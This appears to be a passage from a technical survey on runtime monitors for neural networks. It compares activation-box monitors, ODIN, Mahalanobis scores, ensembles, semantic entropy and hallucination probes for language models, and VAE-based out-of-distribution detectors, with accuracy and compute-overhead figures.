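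They also make boxes for misclassified training images, which Henzinger and colleagues do not do. In the example, the network assigned two images of another class to this one, and their box spans 0.289 to 0.389 in the first dimension and 0.281 to 0.381 in the second. If an input falls in both a "correct" box and an "error" box, the verdict is "uncertain". An input at (0.3, 0.3) would be uncertain with the single large box, but the clustered monitor rejects it because it lies outside A and B. Many uncertain verdicts therefore suggest that the boxes are too coarse, or that the network does not separate its right and wrong predictions at that layer.

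Boxes can also support formal proofs. Engineers cannot check a network's behaviour on every possible image, but they can sometimes prove that its last layers behave acceptably for all activations inside a box. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that the monitor then checks during use whether activations stay inside the box, as the proof assumes.

### The cost of a lookup

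For one layer of *d* neurons, and with *m* boxes or octagons per class, the costs are:

| Record | Numbers stored per class | Steps per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | depends on the patterns | up to *d* |
| Boxes | 2*dm* | up to 2*dm* |
| Octagons | about 2*d*²*m* | up to about 2*d*²*m* |

Octagons are boxes with additional limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neuron activations. If the monitor covers several layers, the time needed to check each layer adds up.

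For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with 512 features, 1,000 classes and 35 boxes per class, a lookup needs up to 2 × 512 × 35, or about 36,000, comparisons. This is 0.002% of the arithmetic of a forward pass. The boxes for all classes take up 143 MB at four bytes per number, about three times as much as the network's weights, but each lookup reads only the 143 kB for the predicted class. On a small device, memory is therefore more likely to be the limit than time.

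Henzinger and colleagues timed their monitor on a laptop in 2019. With boxes in four layers, it took 2.1 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images, or 0.21 ms per image. A monitor with on/off patterns in a single layer of 40 neurons took 17 seconds, and one with octagons took 121 seconds. They ran out of memory at 8 GB when they tried to build the on/off record for a layer of 84 neurons, well below the limit of 200 neurons that Cheng and colleagues give.

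They conclude that boxes add no significant overhead, but they give no time for a forward pass. Their digit network needs only about 2 million multiply-adds, which would take 0.2 ms at ten billion per second, so the overhead ratio may have been close to 1. The ratio should be much smaller for a larger network, judging by the counts for ResNet-18.

### Why finer records raise more false alarms

A box made from few training images is too small even for ordinary inputs. If a cluster contains *n* images, the chance that a similar new image falls outside the recorded range of a given neuron is 2/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value. This chance is 0.04% for *n* = 5,000 and 2% for *n* = 100. In a layer of 84 independent neurons, the chance that at least one is out of range is then 3% for the large cluster and 81% for the small one.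 Actual false-alarm rates should be lower, because real neurons are correlated and ReLU activations cannot fall below zero, but they still rise as clusters get smaller.

One remedy is to tolerate a few violations, an extension that *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* also describes. If the monitor allows two neurons to be out of range, the 81% in the calculation falls to 23%. But the monitor then accepts activations outside the box, so it no longer supports the kind of proof mentioned above. Another remedy is to enlarge the boxes. In a test by Henzinger and colleagues with five known digits, enlarging them by 9% removed all false alarms. On traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

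Researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a collection and treated the rest as novel. Adding test images of the known classes to the record necessarily removed the false alarms, because the monitor always accepts an image in its record. The monitor still detected almost as many novel images, which suggests that a more complete record can reduce false alarms with little loss in detection, provided that engineers can collect the images.

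Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors for a digit network, varying the fineness of the boxes and using pictures of clothing as unknown inputs. In most cases the boxes were too coarse, so the monitors had few false alarms but many misses. Finer clusters caught more of the clothing, and false alarms on correctly classified digits increased only at the finest settings. For four of the ten digits, clustering made no difference. This is an easy test because clothing is very unlike digits, and there is probably less room to refine the boxes when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones.

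### Graded box scores

A plain box gives the same result whether one neuron is slightly out of range or a hundred are far out. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), a 2026 method by Yahiaoui and colleagues, counts how many recorded values fall outside each box of the predicted class and uses the lowest count as a score, which engineers can compare with a threshold. A variant adds up how far the values fall outside their ranges.

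BBAS also covers convolutional layers, where each channel applies one filter at every position in the image. Recording every position separately would make the monitor sensitive to small shifts of the object. Instead, BBAS records three numbers per channel: the lowest response, the highest response, and the share of positions where the channel is active. Yahiaoui and colleagues added these layers one at a time, starting from the end of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR100, and measured the AUROC for OOD images:

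| Layers in the record | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Features and last convolutional layer | 0.847 | 0.777 |
| Features and last two | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| Features and last three | 0.900 | 0.771 |
| Features and last four | 0.899 | 0.762 |

A more detailed record improves detection of images that look very different from the training data but slightly worsens it for similar (near-OOD) images. These share edges, colours and textures with the training images, so the earlier layers add little information about them and some noise. Using more clusters also had mixed results, improving detection on CIFAR10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but slightly reducing it for near-OOD images on CIFAR100, which has 500 per class.

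With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the basic score had an AUROC of 0.755 for near-OOD images and 0.918 for far-OOD images. A combined score, which weights the scores of all classes by their softmax values, reached 0.786 and 0.951. It did better than the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on the same network, but worse than SCALE, which needs no record. A threshold that catches 95% of the near-OOD images would also reject 66% of familiar ones. These figures are for OOD inputs, and BBAS may catch a quite different share of model errors.

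The combined score also takes more computation, because it needs the boxes of every class. In the ResNet-18 example, it requires 36 million comparisons, equal to 2% of the forward pass, instead of 36,000, and the device has to read all 143 MB for each image. Yahiaoui and colleagues report times only for the basic score on CIFAR100, where inference on the whole test set took 4 seconds and scoring took another 0.8 seconds. The overhead ratio is 0.2, although the comparisons amount to less than 0.1% of the network's arithmetic. Better software could probably close much of this gap.

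### Object detectors and language models

*BAM* (2024) applies boxes to object detectors, which can find several objects in one image. It is meant as a simple alternative to OOD methods that require changes to the network's architecture and training. Dario and colleagues use boxes from the same family for their runway detector. A monitor that checks each detection separately cannot detect an object the network missed, because there may be no detection to check. *TRIM* (2026), which concerns detectors for lidar (laser distance measurements), therefore monitors activation statistics. Earlier work it reviews found early layers more informative than final ones for lidar, whose sparse points suit the finer spatial detail of early layers. For image classifiers, most monitors use late layers.

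*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also applies boxes to language models, specifically those fine-tuned for a specialist field with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The monitor is meant to filter out questions beyond the model's competence. It makes boxes from clusters of features in the added layers and enlarges each box according to how much the features vary within its cluster. The lookup again takes time proportional to the number of boxes and features, which is small compared with the time for a large language model's forward pass.

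### Gram matrices

A combination of activations can be unusual even when each activation is within its usual range. The Gram detector checks for such combinations in convolutional layers. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products. The sum is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. These sums are the entries of the Gram matrix, and the detector records each entry's minimum and maximum for each class in training. For a new input, it adds up how far the entries fall outside these ranges across many layers. It repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives more weight to the strongest responses.

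This takes much more computation than a box lookup. For a layer with *C* channels and *P* positions, one Gram matrix needs about *C*²*P*/2 multiply-adds if the program computes each pair of channels only once. A typical 3 × 3 convolution that also has *C* input channels needs 9*C*²*P*. One matrix therefore needs about 6% as many multiply-adds as the layer itself, and matrices for ten powers need more than half as many. For 512 channels and 1,000 classes, storing the ranges for one matrix per class takes about 1 GB. Storing only the range of each row's sum reduces this to 4 MB but loses some detail.

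It is doubtful that the extra computation helps find model errors, since Gram did no better than chance on familiar images in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues. Henzinger and colleagues use octagons, which also record relations between neurons. On MNIST, octagons in one layer caught fewer novel images and raised more false alarms than plain boxes in four layers, and the boxes were about sixty times as fast.

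### Checking the prediction layer by layer

Ferreira and colleagues note that monitoring several layers means engineers do not have to find the single best one. Wu and colleagues found that the output layer was best for handwritten digits, but the fourth layer from the end was usually best for clothing, and they know of no general rule for choosing. Henzinger and colleagues accept an input only if its activations fall within the boxes for every monitored layer. On MNIST, each added layer led to more alarms, most of them correct.

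Dissector and SelfChecker instead determine which class each layer's activations indicate. Dissector attaches a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers. If the network's final prediction is sound, these classifiers should support it increasingly clearly from layer to layer. The prediction is suspect if their support shifts between classes. SelfChecker compares an input's activations at each layer with those of the training images and finds the class in which such activations were most common. It raises an alarm if most of the chosen layers indicate a different class from the final prediction.

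The amount of computation Dissector adds depends mainly on how many values its classifiers take as input. A classifier for 1,000 classes needs about half a million multiply-adds for 512 summarised values, or 0.03% of a ResNet-18 forward pass. For the roughly 200,000 unsummarised values of an early layer, it needs 200 million, or 11%, and Dissector has several such classifiers.

SelfChecker can add far more inference time, because it estimates how common an activation was in training by comparing it with many stored training images, as in a nearest-neighbour search. With the full ImageNet record and 512 values per layer, checking one layer takes about 36% as long as a ResNet-18 forward pass, so checking ten layers would take about as long as 3.6 forward passes. Storing fewer images or neurons reduces this time in proportion.

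## Checks that run the network again or compute gradients

Some checks measure how a prediction changes when the input or the network changes slightly. This generally requires extra passes through the network, which raises the overhead ratio from a few hundredths to 1 or more, and sometimes to 50.

### ODIN step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which processes each image in four steps:

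1. A forward pass computes the logits. ODIN divides them by a constant *T*, called the temperature and often set to 1,000, and applies the softmax function. *S* is the highest resulting value.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of log *S* with respect to the input, which shows how log *S* would respond to a small change in each pixel.
3. ODIN shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises log *S*.
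4. A second forward pass computes *S* for the shifted image. A low value is suspicious.

The prediction itself still comes from the original image.

Each layer does one multiplication in the forward pass and two of about the same size in a full backward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. A full backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes. ODIN runs a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass, so its total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 forward passes, and its overhead ratio is 3.

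*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives the same figure, 300% of a forward pass, in an operation count for ResNet-50. Measured times can be higher. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a batch on ResNet-18 took 18.39 ms with the energy score, 18.63 ms with ReAct and 89.33 ms with ODIN, so the ratio of ODIN's added time to the energy score's time is about 3.9. ODIN doesn't need weight gradients, and a program that skips them does about half the work of the backward pass, which should lower the ratio to about 2.

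### What the temperature and the perturbation add

At a high temperature, exp(*z*/*T*) is close to 1 + *z*/*T*. With *N* classes, *S* is then approximately

*S* ≈ (1/*N*) × (1 + (highest logit − average logit)/*T*)

Ranking images by *S* is therefore almost the same as ranking them by the gap between the highest logit and the average logit. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the gap is 2, and *S* is 0.3340 at a temperature of 1,000, barely above one third. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near this value are 0.00024 apart, so a device that computes in 16 bits should use the gap itself.

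The perturbation raises log *S* by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when their softmax scores match those of unfamiliar ones. If two images both score 0.80 but have gradient sums of 100 and 20, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 raises their scores to about 0.88 and 0.82, and a threshold can then separate them.

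In the 2017 experiments, Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With one network trained on CIFAR10, the plain softmax score accepted 34.7% of a set of unfamiliar images, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. With another network, the share fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. The gain almost disappeared when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. With a network trained on 80 classes of CIFAR100, the softmax score accepted 84.1% of images from the other 20 classes, and ODIN accepted 81.1%.

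These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues tuned *T* and ε for each unfamiliar dataset using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a way to choose ε without unfamiliar images.

ODIN's temperature scaling adds almost no inference time and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), generally helps more than its perturbation. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) reports average AUROCs on ImageNet of 0.793 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.826 for ODIN and 0.827 for the energy score. ODIN did no better than the energy score, which needs no extra pass. Newer one-pass scores make the perturbation even harder to justify. SCALE, for example, took only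 5% longer than the energy score in the 2026 measurements.

### How far back the gradient must travel

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a similar perturbation with the Mahalanobis score at several layers. For each layer, the detector finds the nearest class, computes the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels, shifts the pixels to reduce the distance, and runs the network again up to that layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores.

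If a fraction *d* of the network's arithmetic comes before a layer, the backward pass from that layer takes as much computation as 2*d* forward passes, and repeating the forward computation up to it takes another *d*. Using four layers, at one quarter, one half, three quarters and the end of the network, adds 3 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) = 7.5 forward passes. A detector that uses only the final features adds 3 forward passes.

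Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The detection rates are for a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, and the compute figures are estimates based on the count above.

| Mahalanobis score | AUROC | Detection rate | Added forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final features | 0.939 | 54.5% | almost 0 |
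| Final features, perturbed input | 0.983 | 92.3% | 3 |
| Several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% | almost 0 |
| Several layers, perturbed input | 0.991 | 96.4% | 7.5 with four layers |

Reading several layers improved detection about as much as perturbing the input, while adding only a tiny fraction as much inference time. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that the effect of perturbation depends on the network and the dataset, and that it sometimes brings no improvement.

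GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues introduced, needs a gradient only for the last layer's weights. It measures how strongly these weights would have to change to make the softmax values more equal. Familiar images tend to give larger gradients. Adding up the absolute gradients gives a formula that requires no backward pass:

GradNorm = (1/*C*) × Σ*ᵢ* |*hᵢ*| × Σ*ⱼ* |1 − *C* *pⱼ*|

*h* holds the features, *p* holds the softmax values, and *C* is the number of classes. The second sum is about 3.2 for softmax values of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and 0 for three equal values. On ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, computing the score requires only about 1,500 absolute values and their sums.

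GradNorm did worse when it used gradients from earlier layers. In the 2021 tests on ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.863 with the last layer's gradient, 0.811 with the gradients of all weights and 0.764 with those of the first block. It also did worse on larger networks. Its AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789 when the network was three times as wide. Krumpl and colleagues have since found that detector results vary greatly even between networks of the same size, so GradNorm's early lead over the energy score may not hold elsewhere.

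Propagating gradients back through fewer layers also saves time in language models. *Grad Detect* (2026) compares an answer's gradients with reference gradients for correct and incorrect answers. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the forward pass took 45 ms, the backward pass 38 ms, and the comparison and final classifier 9 ms, for an overhead ratio of 1.04. With gradients from only the last five layers, the total fell from 92 to 68 ms and the ratio to 0.51. The backward pass was faster than the forward pass here, so the rule that it needs twice as much arithmetic is only a rough guide to time.

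*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), which changes features instead of pixels, skips the second forward pass by estimating the new output from the gradient. At a batch size of 16, this took 1.37 times as long as the softmax score, compared with 2.02 times with a real second pass. When ε is small, ODIN should also be able to skip step 4 and instead add ε times the sum of the absolute gradients to log *S*.

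### Dropout sampling, ensembles and altered copies

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero in each training pass so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one neuron. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network *T* times (here *T* is the number of passes, not temperature). The overhead ratio is *T* if the device also makes an ordinary prediction, and *T* − 1 if the average of the passes replaces it. Many networks, including the standard ResNets, have no dropout layers, so engineers have to add them and usually retrain the network.

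A deep ensemble consists of *M* networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Its ratio is *M* − 1 if the average of the networks' outputs is the prediction. Five ResNet-18 networks need 234 MB for their weights, compared with 47 MB for one. Test-time augmentation runs one network on several copies of the image, altered for instance by flipping, shifting or cropping, and each extra copy adds one pass.

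A common measure of disagreement between passes is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. If one pass gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each class. Its entropy is 0.69, the individual entropies are 0.33, and the disagreement is 0.37. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement is 0, although the prediction has an even chance of being wrong. A monitor for model errors should therefore use the averaged prediction as well as the disagreement.

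Feature squeezing is meant to detect adversarial attacks. It removes fine detail from the image, for example by reducing 256 brightness levels to 16 or by smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the network on the simplified copy. With 16 levels spaced 17 apart, pixel values of 119 and 121 both become 119, so a small malicious change may vanish. The monitor raises an alarm if the softmax values for the two versions differ too much. Each kind of squeezing adds one pass through the network. An attacker who knows the kinds of squeezing used can look for a change that survives them. There is also little reason to expect squeezing to reveal an ordinary error, because the network may make the same mistake on the simplified image.

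### What more passes can improve

The average of *T* random passes has a variance of σ²/*T*, where σ² is the variance of a single pass, so its standard deviation falls as 1/√*T*. If a softmax value has a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1 after 4 passes, 0.04 after 25 and 0.02 after 100.

More passes do not change the value that the average approaches. If a network without a class for frogs calls a frog a cat under nearly every selection of neurons, a hundred passes only confirm the wrong answer more precisely. A simple model shows the effect on detection. Suppose that, without sampling noise, the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves whose means are 1.5 standard deviations apart, and that a single pass adds noise with four times the variance of each curve:

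| Passes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Going from 1 pass to 5 gains 0.10, but the next 45 passes add only 0.06. With real detectors, the gains may level off even sooner. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes ROSS, which measures how stable a score is across randomly perturbed copies of an image. Using 5 copies instead of 25 lowered its AUROC by less than 0.5%.

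The benefit of adding members to an ensemble levels off because the members learn from the same data and share many errors. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*) for *M* members. However many members the ensemble has, averaging cannot remove the shared part, ρσ². Five members remove 80% of the variance that averaging can remove, and ten remove 90%.

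### When extra passes can share a batch

The passes for dropout, augmentation and squeezing do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process them as one batch. With ROSS, using 25 copies on a desktop GPU raised the time per image from 9.6 ms to 11.43 ms, an overhead ratio of 0.19 instead of the 24 or 25 expected if the passes ran one after another. But these were CIFAR10 images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a single image that small leaves most of a desktop GPU idle. Twenty-five of them contain 25,600 pixels, about half as many as one 224 × 224 image, the size commonly used for ImageNet.

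Larger images or a smaller processor reduce this advantage. If one image already occupies the whole processor, 25 copies take about 25 times as long, so a 10 ms network takes about 250 ms. A batch also needs memory for the activations of all its copies, and a device without enough memory has to process the copies one after another.

Ensemble members have different weights, so a processor cannot simply treat them as a larger batch. They can run on separate processors, or software can combine their operations if all the weights fit in memory. ODIN's steps must run in order because the second forward pass uses the gradient, which is computed from the first pass. Batching images raises ODIN's throughput, but each image must still go through these steps in order. On a small board such as the Jetson Nano, ODIN and the perturbed Mahalanobis score are among the slowest detectors.

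### Cheaper substitutes for repeated passes

If dropout is used only in the last layers, the device can compute the earlier layers just once. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, repeating only the final layer 50 times takes 26 million multiply-adds, or 1.4% of a forward pass. Repeating the last of the network's four main stages as well takes as much computation as about 11 forward passes, because that stage accounts for 23% of the network's multiply-adds.

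With dropout just before the final layer, sampling is unnecessary. If dropout removes each feature with probability *q* and divides the others by 1 − *q*, the variance of logit *k* is

variance of *zₖ* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × Σ*ᵢ* (*Wₖᵢ* *hᵢ*)²

This takes about as much arithmetic as the last layer, or 0.03% of the forward pass. The check still measures how much the prediction depends on individual features, but not whether the earlier layers would have produced different features. If those layers produce cat features for an image of a frog, every sample uses the same wrong features.

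The savings from a shared-weight ensemble depend on what its members share. Giving ResNet-18 five final layers on one common body adds only 0.1% to its arithmetic, but the members again depend on the same features. BatchEnsemble gives each member its own pair of short vectors per layer, which rescale a common weight matrix. This saves nearly all the extra memory an ordinary ensemble needs and lets the members run together in a batch, but each member still needs the computation of a full pass. MIMO trains several almost independent predictors inside one network and gets all their outputs in one pass. The predictors split the network's neurons between them, so MIMO works best in a network with spare capacity.

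Distillation trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's averaged predictions, which reduces inference to one pass. The average does not show whether the members disagreed or were all unsure, so engineers who need this distinction must also train the new network to predict the spread of the members' predictions. The new network learns to imitate the ensemble only on the images used for distillation, so it may be confident on an unfamiliar image, where the ensemble's disagreement would matter most.

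Deterministic uncertainty methods change the training so that a single pass gives more informative features. An ordinary network can map a familiar and an unfamiliar image to the same features, and then no distance score can tell them apart. These methods limit how much each layer can stretch or compress differences between inputs, then measure distance or density in feature space. The check takes about as much computation as a Mahalanobis score. It does much of what an ensemble does on unfamiliar inputs. Like the Mahalanobis score, it needs the softmax score alongside it to catch errors on familiar ones.

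### Semantic entropy for language models

A language model generates text in tokens (words or parts of words) and needs a forward pass for each one, so the practical unit for measuring added inference time is the time to generate one answer. Differences between answers can reveal uncertainty, but two answers can use different words and mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other (*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, 2025). A second, smaller language model usually judges this. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. If a model answers a question about Australia's capital five times, with three versions of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney", the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all five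 answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if each had a different one.

If the model outputs "Sydney" every time, the entropy is also 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only confabulations, which are false answers that change from one sample to the next. More samples do not help detect a consistent error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) used 25 samples per prompt, but the score still depended only on what the model tends to generate.

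*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including factual questions, summaries, mathematics and code. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting false answers with three of the models tested. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. SelfCheck compares the answer with the sampled ones. SEP, SAPLMA and MIND are probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

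| Detector | Extra answers in use | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheck (text similarity) | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| SEP | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| MIND | 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy came last with all three models, even though it needs five extra answers. On mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, its AUROC was 0.51, against 0.78 for perplexity. This is probably because two long solutions rarely entail each other completely. If nearly every answer forms its own group, the entropy is high for both right and wrong answers. The method is better suited to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, but its AUROC there was 0.70 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, against 0.79 for perplexity.

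The comparison has weaknesses. Li and colleagues used another language model to decide which answers were false, and they trained the supervised probes on examples from the same dataset as the test questions. None of the reported AUROCs is below 0.50, so they may have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than chance. This would raise the AUROCs of weak detectors most, so it doesn't explain the poor results of semantic entropy.

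In their time measurements for 100 examples on the smallest Llama, perplexity took 4.5 seconds and semantic entropy 443.8 seconds, but the time for perplexity excludes generating the original answers. Another detector that uses the same five samples, with almost no further processing, took 435.3 seconds, so generating one set of 100 answers took about 87 seconds. If the original answers took as long, the overhead ratio is about 5.1 for semantic entropy and 0.05 for perplexity. Grouping the answers by meaning accounts for about 2% of the time semantic entropy adds. Generating the samples in one batch can reduce the delay, but the extra work still uses server capacity that other requests need.

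### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

A semantic entropy probe moves most of this computation to training. Engineers sample several answers to each training question, calculate their semantic entropy and train a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. In use, the classifier needs activations from only one answer. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats across samples. Training on answers labelled right or wrong can avoid this limit, but someone has to label them.

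Li and colleagues used such labels for the SEP results in the table, so those results do not measure how well a probe reproduces semantic entropy. They also timed a variant called SEP-SE, which appears to be closer to the original. Its AUROC averaged 0.73 on four datasets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for perplexity. Preparing and running it on 100 examples took 452.9 seconds because of the sampled answers, but once prepared, it scored each example in 0.87 ms.

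Other probes add similarly little time. In *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), a probe took 0.0126 seconds per question, about 2% of the roughly 0.64 seconds it took to generate the answer. These times come from large batches on a data-centre GPU.

A probe's performance on new models and questions is less certain. *ICR Probe* (2025) presented a one-pass detector that tracks how activations change from layer to layer, and compared it with semantic entropy. In the later tests by Li and colleagues, the detector's average AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.61 on the three models above, lower than perplexity's on each.

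Perplexity and answer length are therefore sensible minimum standards for any new probe. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that length alone predicts false answers surprisingly well. Semantic entropy remains an option when engineers have neither labelled answers nor access to activations, because it can work from the generated text alone. Engineers can also reserve it for answers flagged by a score that takes less compute.

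## Checks made by a second network

A monitor can also be a separate network with its own weights. Its inference time then depends on its own size, so its overhead ratio is lower when the monitored network is larger. Such a monitor doesn't need access to the monitored network's activations or have to wait for its forward pass, although the two networks may compete for the same GPU.

### Autoencoder detectors

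An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable instead of a single value. The decoder can then rebuild several slightly different versions of the same image from randomly drawn latent values.

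Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a VAE to monitor an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. The monitored network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. They trained the VAE on the same 8,160 images as this network and set aside another 2,040 for calibration. The detector processes each camera image in five steps:

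1. The encoder computes the means and standard deviations of 1,024 latent variables.
2. The detector draws *N* random points from these distributions, and the decoder rebuilds an image from each.
3. The detector adds up the squared pixel differences between each rebuilt image and the original.
4. It converts each of these errors into a p-value, the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. If 102 of the 2,040 have one, the p-value is 0.05.
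5. It combines the *N* p-values into one number and adds up the evidence from successive images.

Step 4 is called conformal prediction. For familiar images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of them. The braking system receives 20 images per second, so this would cause about one false alarm per second, which step 5 is meant to prevent.

The combined number in step 5 is a martingale, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the image being familiar. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the winnings by ε*p*^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, the factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.71 for a p-value of 0.5. Ten p-values of 0.01 multiply to almost 10 million, and ten of 0.5 to 0.03. The detector averages the product over all values of ε:

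*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏*ₖ* ε *pₖ*^(ε−1) dε

Each factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. If the p-values were also independent, *M* would exceed 100 for at most 1% of familiar images. But all *N* p-values come from the same camera image, so if that image is hard to rebuild, they will probably all be low, and the 1% limit doesn't hold. In one ordinary drive, the p-values dropped when a speed-limit sign came into view, because the VAE rebuilt the sign poorly.

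The detector therefore combines *M* over successive images, using the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure. For each new image, it adds log *M* − δ to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, a single image with log *M* = 100 adds 94 and causes no alarm. If log *M* stays at 20, the total grows by 14 per image and exceeds 156 at the twelfth image, after 0.6 seconds.

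Cai and Koutsoukos tested these settings with *N* = 10 in 200 simulated drives. The detector raised an alarm in all 92 drives in which rain became heavier than in the training images, and in none of the other 108. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same drives, so the detector would probably make some errors on new drives. In a second test, on a driving network, the detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives in which an attacker had painted misleading lines on the road, but only 69 of these drives ended in a crash.

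The median times show how much the decoder adds:

| Network | Time per image | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored distance network | 3.91 ms | – |
| VAE detector, *N* = 5 | 18.71 ms | 4.8 |
| VAE detector, *N* = 10 | 37.41 ms | 9.6 |
| VAE detector, *N* = 20 | 75.22 ms | 19.2 |
| Encoder-only detector | 2.19 ms | 0.56 |

Only the encoder-only detector's times are comparable to those of the monitored networks, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the other detectors' times this way too. With *N* = 20, the VAE detector takes longer than the 50 ms between images. Its time is almost exactly proportional to *N*, which suggests that the program repeats the encoding for every draw, although one encoding is enough. Encoding once and decoding all the draws in one batch would probably save much of the time.

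### Scoring without the decoder

The encoder-only detector in the table uses deep support vector data description (SVDD). Engineers train its network to map all familiar images close to one fixed point. The detector then uses a new image's distance from that point as its anomaly score, without reconstructing the image or drawing samples.

A VAE can also do without its decoder once training is over. Training pushes each latent variable towards a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the detector can measure how far an image's latent variables depart from it. For a variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the departure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

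½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 for μ = 2 and σ = 1.

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes such a detector, built from a β-VAE. During training, the factor β encourages different latent variables to respond to different properties of the scene. One variable responded mainly to rain and another to brightness, so the detector could also indicate why an image was unusual. On a road absent from the training images, the overall score rose above its threshold, but the scores for rain and brightness did not.

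Leaving out the decoder saved memory but not time. The detector used 2.49 GB, compared with 3.6 GB for a VAE that rebuilds the image. On one processor core, the detector took 74 ms per image with five selected latent variables and about 400 ms with all 30, while the rebuilding VAE took 53 ms. On one network, going from 5 variables to 30 raised the detector's time from 75 to 379 ms, or about 12 ms per variable. With five variables, that leaves about 15 ms for the encoder and everything else, so the conformal and martingale calculations took most of the time. These calculations involve very little arithmetic, and a more efficient program could probably make the detector faster than the rebuilding VAE.

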